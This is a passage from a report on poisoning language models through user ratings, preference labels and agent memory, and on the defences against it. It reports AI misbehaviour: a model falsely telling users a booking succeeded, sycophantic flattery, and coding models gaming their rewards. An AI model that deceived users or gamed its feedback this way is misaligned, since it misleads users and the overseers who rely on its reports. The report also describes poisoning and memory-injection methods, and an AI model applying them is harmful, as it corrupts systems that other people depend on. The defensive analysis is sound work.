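For each comparison, the training program adjusts the model to reduce the loss −ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where *y*⁺ is the answer the rater preferred and *y*⁻ is the other one. If *d* is answer A's score minus answer B's, a vote for A pushes *d* up with a strength of 1 − σ(*d*), and a vote for B pushes it down with a strength of σ(*d*). A vote therefore changes the scores more when the model gave it a lower probability.

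This gives a lone false vote a surprising amount of influence. If A leads by 2 points, σ(2) is about 0.88. Another honest vote for A pushes the gap up by 0.12 units, while a false vote for B pushes it down by 0.88, undoing about seven honest votes. The advantage shrinks as the gap closes, however. With *n* votes for A and *m* for B, the pushes balance at

*d* = ln(*n*/*m*)

With 90 honest votes and 10 false ones, *d* settles at about 2.2, and the model still gives A a 90% chance of being preferred. An attacker has more influence on questions that few honest people rate. If a question about a small hotel's refund terms gets 3 honest votes and 10 false ones, A's chance falls to 23%. This calculation treats each question separately. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all questions, so honest votes about other hotels may help offset the false ones, which may also distort the model's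 scores for other questions.

The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. The usual method for this, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), looks for a model π that maximises

(average score of its answers) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this stage, and KL measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from π_ref's. A larger β keeps the new model closer to π_ref.

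Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical shortcut: the best possible solution to the problem above gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(*y*|*x*) e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). Turning this around expresses the score in terms of probabilities, as β ln(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to *x*. That term cancels in a comparison, which leaves

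P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln(π(A|*x*)/π_ref(A|*x*)) − β ln(π(B|*x*)/π_ref(B|*x*)))

The training program can now adjust the assistant directly, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Before training, π equals π_ref and the formula gives 50%. With β = 0.1, raising this to 73% requires A to become about 22,000 times more likely relative to B. Small changes to each token are enough, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For two 100-token answers, the model could reach this factor by making each token of A 5% more likely and each token of B 5% less likely. With β = 0.5, the required factor is only 7.4, so a lower β lets the same comparison move the model much further.

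Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from votes on single answers, such as a thumbs-up, rather than from comparisons between answers. It makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely, relative to a reference model. It suits chatbots because most users see only one answer.

### Products that retrain within hours

Cursor Tab turns behaviour into numbers more directly. In a simplified example, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its expected reward is

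0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Cursor's model earns the most reward by showing only suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Each update makes an action more or less likely in proportion to its reward. The estimate behind the update is valid only for actions that the current model took, so Cursor has to release the new model and collect fresh data before the next step. Jackson and colleagues report that this takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

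In the simplified version, one false acceptance cancels out three honest rejections. Suppose honest programmers accept a type of suggestion 15% of the time. Its expected reward is then −0.10, and the model learns not to show it. If about 12% of the accounts that saw it were fake and always accepted, the expected reward would become positive. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on later suggestions, so the real threshold would differ.

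In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model for larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours. It gathers billions of tokens from live use, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the parameters, and runs a set of tests before release. In a comparison run with real users, Composer's code stayed in place 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

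These gains are modest, but they show that continuous training on user behaviour already works in a commercial product. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* favours the same approach and predicts major gains from it, although its experiments used a fixed dataset. Neither of Cursor's accounts discusses malicious users. A five-hour cycle leaves little time to investigate an odd pattern in the feedback before the model is trained on it, though an attacker's contribution would be diluted by billions of tokens from other users.

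### Poisoning a model with votes alone

An attacker who can only use a chatbot and vote on its answers has much less control than one who edits a training file, because the model writes every answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that limited control is enough to poison the model. The simulated attacker, with the same access as any customer, gets the model to state a chosen falsehood some of the time and upvotes the answers that contain it.

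The team, mostly from MIT, trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples of feedback. In the main tests, 200 of these (10%) were poisoned. One aim was to make the model treat a made-up animal as real. Given a true and a false statement about the animal, the original model chose the false one 5% of the time. After KTO training on the votes, this rose to 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. It reached 97% when the attacker could write the training examples directly. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who looked only at such scores would have missed the attack.

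The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues had found for pretraining. With false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%.

The results look much weaker when the model has to write its own answer. For the made-up animal and the false news, the model went back to its original answers in tests with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, false statements appeared in 16% of answers. But with the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model produced insecure code in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen something a model already does than replace what it knows.

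They also repeated the animal test with DPO and describe the effect as comparable, but they report figures of only 11% for the two-option questions and 5% for free answers. The choice of training method therefore seems to matter more than they suggest.

Two features of the setup favoured the attacker. The ordinary feedback came from a general-purpose dataset, so no honest user voted on the made-up animal (*n* = 0 in the formula above). The researchers also put the votes straight into a training set, without a live service's account limits or any private safeguards. The experiment shows that a few hundred votes can change a small model if they reach training, but not how many would reach it in a commercial product.

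### Flipped preferences in RLHF and DPO

A paid rater, or a supplier of preference data, can do more damage by marking the worse answer as better. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) flipped labels in a set of 42,537 comparisons about harmful requests and, for backdoor attacks, also added a trigger to the request. They found that flipping 0.5% of the labels, about 212 comparisons, could make a DPO-trained model give harmful answers when the trigger was present. They contrast this with earlier work by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, in which attacks on PPO needed at least 4%.

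The eightfold difference depends a lot on how the researchers chose the comparisons. They first trained a model on the clean data, then used it to find the comparisons that would affect training most. The results below are for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

| Labels flipped | Chosen at random | Chosen for influence |
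|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |

An attacker who chose comparisons at random also had to poison about 4% of them to compromise DPO. DPO seems to differ from PPO because an attacker can work out which comparisons matter, whereas Rando and Tramèr gained nothing from a similar selection against PPO. Finding these comparisons requires a good deal of access, including to the clean data and the model itself. The most influential comparisons for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models in the study, so selecting them with a different model may not help much.

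Attacks without a trigger were far harder. Even when the attacker chose which comparisons to flip, they had to flip 25% of the data to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. Without a trigger, false labels that favour harmful answers conflict with all the honest labels, whereas a trigger gives the false labels a separate pattern that no honest comparison contradicts.

Theory also suggests that it matters which comparisons an attacker chooses. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that an attacker who can only flip labels in a fixed dataset has less freedom than one who sets numerical rewards, and that the effect on the model is harder to predict. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them. It also describes a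 newer attack that flips a small, carefully selected subset of labels.

### When two datasets contain poison

Most experiments poison one dataset and keep the others clean. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned both the fine-tuning examples and the preference data, using the same trigger. They tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples, 4,500 were refusals, and the attacker altered only refusals.

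For the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, followed by DPO, they measured how often a request with the trigger produced a harmful answer:

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference comparisons poisoned | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Preference training on clean data seemed to remove the backdoor planted during fine-tuning entirely, but a small amount of poisoned preference data brought it back. Sanderson and colleagues treat poisoning 0.5% of the refusals plus 1% of the preference data as the same budget as poisoning 1.5% of the preference data, but the two datasets differ in size. Half a percent of the refusals is about 23 examples. If their preference set was as large as the one Pathmanathan and colleagues took from the same source, the divided attack needed about 450 poisoned examples,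 while 1.5% of the preference data would be about 640.

With PPO, neither attack achieved much alone. Poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect on a model with clean fine-tuning. Combining it with poisoned fine-tuning data succeeded on the larger models but failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. These results make PPO look harder to poison than Rando and Tramèr's result suggested, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. Running a clean round of DPO before PPO largely suppressed the backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

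The attack is limited because it requires access to two datasets, possibly from two suppliers. When the researchers simulated independent attackers with different triggers, the attacks didn't strengthen each other in the same way, and the later one dominated. Still, a company that fine-tunes on old support conversations and then trains on ratings may be getting both datasets from the same customers. A test after each stage could fail to detect the fine-tuning backdoor or predict how the next batch of ratings will affect it.

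Sanderson and colleagues left out a newer form of training that scores answers with a fixed rule, such as whether a calculation is correct. This training uses no preference labels, so attackers have none to flip. A travel company could score answers about fares and dates this way, but could hardly score whether an apology sounded sincere.

### Honest ratings and the April 2025 rollback

Feedback can make a model worse even without false accounts or flipped labels. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and found that it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had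 been keeping sycophancy in check.

Users who pressed thumbs-up on an agreeable answer were accurately reporting that they liked it. The mistake was treating that reaction as a measure of whether the answer was good for them. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The checks before release failed partly because they relied on evidence similar to the training signal. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. However, such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to raise those ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results from users.

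The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

In its early assessment, the company didn't say how much of the change came from the ratings. It had also altered how the model used memory and added newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The episode is therefore good evidence that a release process can miss harm caused by honest approval, but weaker evidence of how much harm the ratings caused by themselves.

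Meta's experiment gives a cleaner measurement, because its three models differed only in the weight of the reward for Love reactions (hearts). At the highest weight, the rate of hearts rose by 28%, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. At a third of that weight, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request.

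### When a model influences its own feedback

The heavily trained Meta model also began to say goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye repeatedly. The original users gave honest feedback, but training rewarded the model for saying goodbye, which only accompanied good conversations. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

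A model can go further and change what users know before they rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 over several rounds of KTO, using ratings from simulated users. In one setting, which closely resembles the travel assistant, a user asks for a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Because admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to cast doubt on whether the user should travel.

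In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a temptation such as drug use, and some of them rewarded answers that encouraged it. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged the temptation, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor because the harmful behaviour appears only when certain cues are present, although no attacker planted it in this case. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

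Adding safety examples and filtering the training conversations only partly helped, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The same pattern appeared in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

All the ratings came from other language models, so we can't tell from the study how often real customers would reward such behaviour. The researchers also chose settings where they expected trouble, and they call one of them unrealistic. But the booking case only requires that customers can't see error messages, and nearly all of them can't. A travel company could easily create this incentive by asking for a rating before the confirmation email is due.

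Composer exploited its scoring system in a similar way. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call on tasks it would probably fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it was not penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures, and changed the reward again after monitoring showed that edits were declining. They argue that live users make reward hacking easier to notice, because people trying to get work done will complain. That is plausible when code fails to run, but less so when a customer believes a false booking confirmation.

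A model can also influence its successors through the text it produces. In late 2025, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality setting, which gave higher scores to answers containing such creatures. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The habit also spread to answers without the setting, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT‑5.5. Probably, training rewarded the word, the model used it more, and developers then trained on the model's answers. The goblins were harmless, but the same loop could carry a false refund rule from one version of the travel assistant to the next.

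These cases differ from poisoning in where the fault lies, which affects what a defender can find. False votes come from an account that somebody could trace. An honest but misleading rating comes from a real customer, so identity checks would not exclude it. When the model has hidden an error, the customer's rating is also sincere, and a defender can tell that it is wrong only from a record of what happened, such as the failed booking.

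### When feedback becomes memory

On the second path, a system learns without training. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on the memory of AI agents, describes the process as

*c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

Before session *t*, the retrieval rule ρ searches the memory *M*ₜ₋₁ left by earlier sessions for material relevant to the user's request *x*ₜ. The system adds the result, *c*ₜ, to the request that the model reads. A stored note therefore affects a session only when the retrieval rule selects it. This limits the damage from a note about one hotel, but a note that applies to all requests could affect every later conversation.

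A memory of past successes can mislead an agent in the same way as a reward. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave seven leading models records of earlier cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the feedback each had received. If a service agent's records showed that refunds earned good ratings, for example, it might offer a refund to someone who hadn't asked for one. Although their parameters hadn't changed, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action that had worked well before but went against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases.

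The researchers wrote the records for these 40 cases by hand, so the 60% isn't an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice. They also tested a coding agent that built its own memory. After three rounds of summarising what had worked on ordinary programming tasks, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%, and carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) extended the test of customer service and the other three areas to 11 models and again found much more unsafe behaviour once agents used their stored successes.

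*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) showed that an attacker could place harmful records in an agent's memory by sending it requests, without direct access to the memory store. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identified four channels through which agents write to memory. They found that agents designed to save and retrieve more, which makes them seem more attentive, were easier to exploit.

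Companies have already tried this for advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that told AI assistants to remember a business as a trusted source or to recommend it. The companies hid most of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, so the instruction reached the assistant as if the user had written it. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked, and reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time.

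A false note in one customer's personal memory affects that customer, while a false case in a shared store can affect every user, much as a parameter change does. Memory and parameter changes can also combine. Williams and colleagues suggest that a user's ratings could train a model to behave harmfully only when that user's own profile is in its memory.

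## Controls when feedback is turned into a model update

A customer's rating can't change the assistant's parameters until somebody trains on it. Before then, the travel company can hold the rating, check who sent it, give it less weight or discard it. After training, the company can still refuse to release the new model. An update gate puts these checks in a fixed order, so no feedback reaches the live model without passing them.

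*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam" so that its filter would learn to let such messages through. Gmail faced at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

### Quarantine, authentication and duplicates

New feedback first goes into quarantine, a store that the training program can't read. A campaign that is hard to see in its first hour may be obvious after a week, when 300 accounts opened on the same day have all praised one provider. The wait also slows down an attacker's experiments. If ratings change the model within five hours, the attacker can find out the same day whether a trick worked. Bursztein similarly advises telling people who probe a classifier as little as possible, as late as possible.

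Authentication ties each rating to an account and to an answer the assistant gave that account. This blocks forged records, but not the attack by Hillel and colleagues, in which ordinary users vote on genuine answers. The company could also accept ratings only from customers who completed a booking. Fake accounts would then cost more, but the company would lose ratings from people who gave up because the assistant didn't help them.

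Duplicates are harder to handle in feedback than in documents. The NSA and its partners recommend fuzzy matching or clustering to find near-duplicates, which may differ only in formatting, abbreviations or errors. But if a payment page breaks, a thousand customers may send almost the same complaint, and each complaint is separate evidence of the fault. A sensible filter therefore removes repeats from one account, or from accounts that appear linked, and keeps those from unrelated customers.

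### Limiting each contributor's influence

Suppose 10,000 accounts leave ratings for the assistant. An attacker controls 200 of them and sends 50 ratings from each, while the other 9,800 send two each. The attacker has 2% of the accounts but supplies 10,000 of the 29,600 ratings, or about 34%.

If the company counts at most two ratings per account, the attacker's share falls to 400 out of 20,000, or 2%. A gentler option is to give each further rating from an account less weight, for example by counting the first in full, the second at one-half and the third at one-third. Bursztein suggests both approaches.

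| Rule | Fake ratings, after weighting | Honest ratings, after weighting | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10,000 | 19,600 | 33.8% |
| Decreasing weights | 900 | 14,700 | 5.8% |
| Two per account | 400 | 19,600 | 2.0% |
| Two per account, but 5,000 fake accounts | 10,000 | 19,600 | 33.8% |

The last row shows that an attacker can get round the cap by adding 4,800 accounts that each send two ratings. This brings the attacker back to 34%, and no single account looks unusually active. Bursztein blames the widespread use of rate limits for much of the black market in accounts and internet addresses. A cap therefore makes an attack more expensive, in this case by requiring 25 times as many accounts, but doesn't set an upper limit on the attack. Limits on each internet address or payment card raise the cost further.

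Even without new accounts, an attacker with 2% of the ratings could still do damage. That share amounts to 400 ratings, and Hillel and colleagues changed a small model's choices with 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary examples. The attacker can also aim all 400 at one target. If honest customers spread their 19,600 ratings evenly over 1,000 hotels, each hotel gets about 20, and the attacker supplies 95% of the ratings for the chosen hotel. The company should therefore calculate the share for each hotel or topic as well as for the whole batch.

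### Medians, trimmed averages and honest minorities

Robust aggregation combines ratings so that a few extreme values can't distort the result much. Suppose 70 honest customers give a provider two stars and 30 fake accounts give it five. The average is 2.9, but the median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, is still 2. A trimmed average drops a fixed share of the ratings at each end. Dropping 30% from each end gives 2, while dropping 20% leaves in ten fake ratings and gives 2.5.

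The median works only while honest ratings are in the majority, and trimming works fully only if the attacker's share is no larger than the share removed at each end. These conditions must hold for each provider separately. For example, an attacker who submits 2% of all ratings but 95% of one hotel's ratings would control that hotel's median.

A developer can limit how much each contributor's feedback changes a model's parameters. The training program calculates the change that each contributor's feedback would cause, shortens any change longer than a fixed length *L*, and averages the results. If *k* of *N* contributors are dishonest, they can add at most *kL*/*N* to the average change, which is 2% of *L* for 200 accounts out of 10,000. This limit applies to each update separately, so small changes in the same direction can still add up over many updates.

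All these methods treat an honest minority like an attacker. If 70 customers give an airport transfer five stars and 30 wheelchair users give it one star because the driver refused to take them, the median is five stars, just as it would be if the 30 low ratings came from fake accounts.

### Rejection on negative impact

A developer can measure how training on a piece of feedback affects the model, instead of judging whether the feedback looks odd. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) introduced this method, called rejection on negative impact, to defend the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker in the paper used the word-stuffing trick described earlier, with a whole dictionary in each message. When attack messages made up about 1% of the training set, the best practical version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate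 mail.

To test a new message *Q*, the researchers drew a training set *T* of 20 messages and a separate test set *V* of 50 from the existing mail. They trained one filter on *T* and another on *T* plus *Q*, then compared their errors on *V*. They repeated this five times and averaged the results:

impact of *Q* = average of (errors on *V* with *Q* − errors on *V* without *Q*)

If the impact is too high, the filter never trains on *Q*. The tiny training set matters because one message among 21 can have a visible effect that would disappear among 10,000.

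The test caught every dictionary message and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary message made the filter correctly recognise at least 6.8 fewer legitimate emails on average, out of about 25 in the test set. For ordinary spam, the drop was at most 4.4. The gap isn't wide, and the experiment was small.

The method failed against a focused attack. In this attack, a contractor sends a customer spam containing rivals' names and products so that the customer's filter will block the rivals' bids. When the attacker sent 300 such messages and guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. The method missed these messages because they did no unusual damage on *V*, which contained no rival bids.

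Rejection on negative impact therefore depends on a trusted, up-to-date test set that covers whatever the attacker wants to change. If the travel company has just shortened its free-cancellation period and the test questions still contain the old rule, honest corrections will look harmful and the gate will reject them.

Testing every rating this way would be impractical for a large language model, because one rating has almost no measurable effect and each test requires more training. The company could instead test groups of ratings, such as all those from accounts opened in the same week. This might reveal a crude campaign, but only if the attacker's accounts fall in the same group.

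### Anomaly detection on poisoned preferences

Screening a batch for unusual examples takes fewer resources but has worked poorly on preference data. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested several methods from image classification on preference data in which 5% of the comparisons were poisoned.

The spectral method described earlier works only if poisoned examples are separated from clean ones in the model's internal representations. The researchers found no such separation in their language models, even though the backdoor worked. They also grouped examples by their gradients, the direction each example pushes the parameters. The few groups that were mostly poison had only one to five examples each, so removing them would have achieved very little.

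They then sorted the examples by loss, which measures how badly the model's prediction fits the label. Removing the 10% with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Removing low-loss examples caught about 60% of the poison when the attacker had chosen the comparisons with the most influence on training, perhaps because the model had learned those false labels so well that their loss was low. The low-loss filter failed when the attacker had chosen comparisons at random or by their gradients. A defender doesn't know how the attacker chose the comparisons, and the filter also removes clean examples that the model has learned well.

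These methods came from image research, so the study provides little evidence about filters designed for language. Pathmanathan and colleagues also recommend checking that nobody has altered the requests in a preference dataset, because attacks without a trigger needed far more poisoned data. This check helps with data from a supplier, but it doesn't help much with live feedback, where users write the requests themselves and can include any phrase they like.

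### Filters in supervised and reinforcement learning

In a project at LASR Labs, a London research programme, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) tested filters on language data in both kinds of training. Their paper, *Insider Training*, assumed an attacker inside the developer's organisation, who might be an employee or an AI model that helps with training. The training was officially meant to make a 12-billion-parameter model give shorter answers, but the attacker wanted to make it fond of either turkeys or the United Kingdom.

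For supervised fine-tuning, a model instructed to love the chosen subject wrote 10,000 short answers, and the researchers removed any that mentioned the subject openly. For reinforcement learning, they added prompts that invited the model to talk about the subject, and a grader gave extra reward for praising it. The training set had 500 prompts.

They tried three filters. One used GPT-5-mini to look for suspicious themes, another flagged words that were unusually frequent, and the third flagged prompts whose meaning was closer to the rest of the suspect data than to a clean dataset. As a baseline, they removed 10% of the data at random. The table gives the share of poisoned examples that each method caught, with the share of clean examples it wrongly removed in brackets.

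| Attack | Data poisoned | AI review | Word frequency | Meaning | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, turkeys | 100% | 4% | 2% | 16% | 10% |
| Supervised, UK | 100% | 10% | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Reinforcement, turkeys | 25% | 19% (0%) | 32% (1%) | 68% (1%) | 7% (11%) |
| Reinforcement, UK, custom prompts | 25% | 7% (3%) | 11% (1%) | 6% (0%) | 7% (11%) |
| Reinforcement, UK, existing prompts | 50% | 23% (16%) | 6% (3%) | 11% (0%) | 8% (12%) |

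None of the filters stopped the supervised attacks, but they had almost no chance of doing so because every example was poisoned. A filter that removed 16% of the examples left a dataset that was still 100% poisoned. The result is more relevant to attacks by an insider who writes a whole dataset than to attacks from a few hundred fake accounts.

The reinforcement learning results depend heavily on the subject. Filtering by meaning would cut the poisoned share of the turkey prompts from 25% to about 10%, but would leave the custom UK prompts at about 24%. After filtering, the models favoured the UK less, but random removal had much the same effect. Draganov and colleagues therefore couldn't rule out that the attacks had weakened by chance.

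Filtering prompts also leaves a corrupt grader in place. If a company uses an AI model to turn live customer comments into rewards, it has to protect and test that model as well as screen the comments.

The filters were also hard to calibrate. The researchers used ordinary instructions to set the word-frequency filter to flag 10% of clean data. When they ran it on a clean dataset of harmful requests, of the kind developers use to teach refusals, it flagged 77.6% of them, while the filter based on meaning flagged 13.6%. If a travel company calibrated a word filter in a quiet month, the filter might delete most of the feedback about an airline strike.

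### Learning from preferences when some are false

Other defences accept that false comparisons will get through and change the learning method. Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, study a program that learns while people are still giving feedback. It compares each possible behaviour with a fixed reference *m* times and records the share of comparisons *o* that the behaviour wins. The defender assumes that an attacker can change at most *C* of the *m* results, and corrects the share upwards:

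*o*′ = *o* + *γ*(1 − *o*), where *γ* = *C*/(*C* + *m*)

Suppose a behaviour wins 60 of 100 comparisons, but an attacker turns ten of the wins into losses. This lowers the recorded share of wins to 50%. With *C* = 10, *γ* is about 0.09, and the corrected share is about 54.5%. The correction is meant to keep the program from rejecting good behaviour too early because an attacker has marked it down.

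However, the correction never changes the order of two behaviours. If another behaviour honestly wins 55 comparisons, it still ranks above the one whose wins the attacker reduced from 60 to 50. The guarantee that the program ends up with a nearly optimal policy therefore relies on *m* being so large that *C* false results hardly matter.

In the researchers' simulation, a program learns to move around an 11-by-11 grid. According to their formulas and settings, each behaviour needs about 8 trillion comparisons, of which the attacker may change about 5 million, or one in 1.6 million. Under attack, the protected program chose the best move 97.72% of the time, the same as an unprotected program without an attacker. This result confirms the theory for a very weak attack, but it provides almost no evidence about how well the defence would protect a chatbot that gets 20 ratings per hotel.

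The defender also has to know *C*. If each account could vote only once on each comparison, the company could work out *C* from the number of fake accounts, but it usually doesn't know that number. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can help if the attacker can change an unlimited number of results.

### Comparing the candidate with the current model

Once the feedback passes these checks, the company trains a candidate, a new version of the model that isn't yet live, and compares it with the current model on protected tests. These are questions that customers can't influence and that never enter the training data. Bursztein calls such a set a "golden dataset" and recommends that it include known attacks as well as normal content. A new classifier must classify its contents correctly before launch.

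An average score can hide a targeted change. Suppose the company has 10,000 test questions, and ten of them concern the attacker's chosen hotel. If the candidate gets all ten wrong and is otherwise unchanged, its accuracy falls from 90% to 89.9%. The standard error of a 90% score on 10,000 questions is 0.3 percentage points, so nobody would notice the drop. A separate score for that hotel would fall to zero, but the company can calculate that score only if it has written questions about the hotel. Even that score may stay the same if the model misbehaves only after a secret phrase.

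The company can look for changes in the model's answers without guessing the target. In a dark launch, the candidate answers the same live questions as the current model, but customers see only the current model's answers. Staff can then list the topics on which the two models disagree most. Bursztein also suggests backtesting, which runs the comparison on past traffic. Many of the differences will be improvements or reflect real changes in the world, so staff have to read them. The comparison misses the attack if no customer asks about the target during the test.

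A gate that compares each candidate only with the current model can also miss slow poisoning, just as weekly comparisons miss slow drift. If the gate accepts any candidate that loses less than 0.5 percentage points, 20 successive updates can each lose 0.2 points and pass, for a total loss of four points. Comparing each candidate with an older approved model as well would reveal the cumulative loss.

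Some problems don't show up in scores. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a launch, even if trials with users looked good. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial phase for users who volunteer. These changes would probably have stopped the April 2025 update, but a test designed for one failure may not catch a different one.

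### Staged release and the way back

A staged release gives the candidate model to a small group of customers first. It catches broad faults well, such as flattering everyone, provided the company measures more than the ratings it trained on. It is much less effective against a narrow change, such as one that affects only answers about a particular hotel. If the company has 100,000 conversations a day and gives the candidate 1% of them, a hotel that comes up once in 10,000 conversations will appear in the trial about once every ten days.

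The trial group may also include attackers. In the earlier example, if the company picks accounts at random, about 2% of the group will be fake, but without a cap on each contributor those accounts will again supply a third of the ratings. The cap therefore has to apply to the trial results as well as the training data.

So that it can undo a poisoned update, the company saves the parameters of earlier models along with the settings and feedback that produced them. While it restores an old version, it can reduce the harm by changing the assistant's instructions, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The company also has to find out when the poisoning began. If it produces a new version every five hours, a campaign discovered after a week may have affected more than 30 versions, and restoring yesterday's would not remove the poison.

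The company also has to clean the stored feedback before it trains again, or the next update will bring the problem back. If each rating is still linked to its account, the company can remove all ratings from the accounts involved. It should be wary of even honest ratings from the affected period, because customers were reacting to answers from a poisoned model.

### The cost in freshness and lost feedback

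Quarantining feedback for a week means the assistant may give an outdated answer for a week after customers have corrected it. The delay is also a problem for training methods like Cursor's, which need feedback on the current version of the model. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. At one version every five hours, feedback held for a week would be about 33 versions old. Cursor could keep the data matched to the model by releasing only once a week, but would lose most of the benefit of a fast cycle.

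Filtering can remove more honest ratings than fake ones. Suppose a filter catches 60% of the fakes in the batch of 20,000 ratings, 400 of which are fake, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It removes 240 fake ratings and 980 honest ones, so about four in five deleted ratings are honest. The fake share falls from 2% to about 0.9%.

The lost ratings are unlikely to be a random sample. OWASP warns that anomaly filters may remove rare but valid examples. For the travel company, these could be ratings from customers who write in a less common language, travel with medical equipment or book unusual routes. The assistant probably already serves these customers worst, and the filter would remove the feedback that could improve their service.

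OWASP suggests two thresholds, so that the system deletes only the most unusual examples and sends the moderately unusual ones to a person. Reviewing all 1,220 flagged ratings at a minute each would take staff about 20 hours. A company that updates its model once a week could manage that, but one that updates it every five hours would need at least four people reading continuously.

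## Controls on feedback while the system is running

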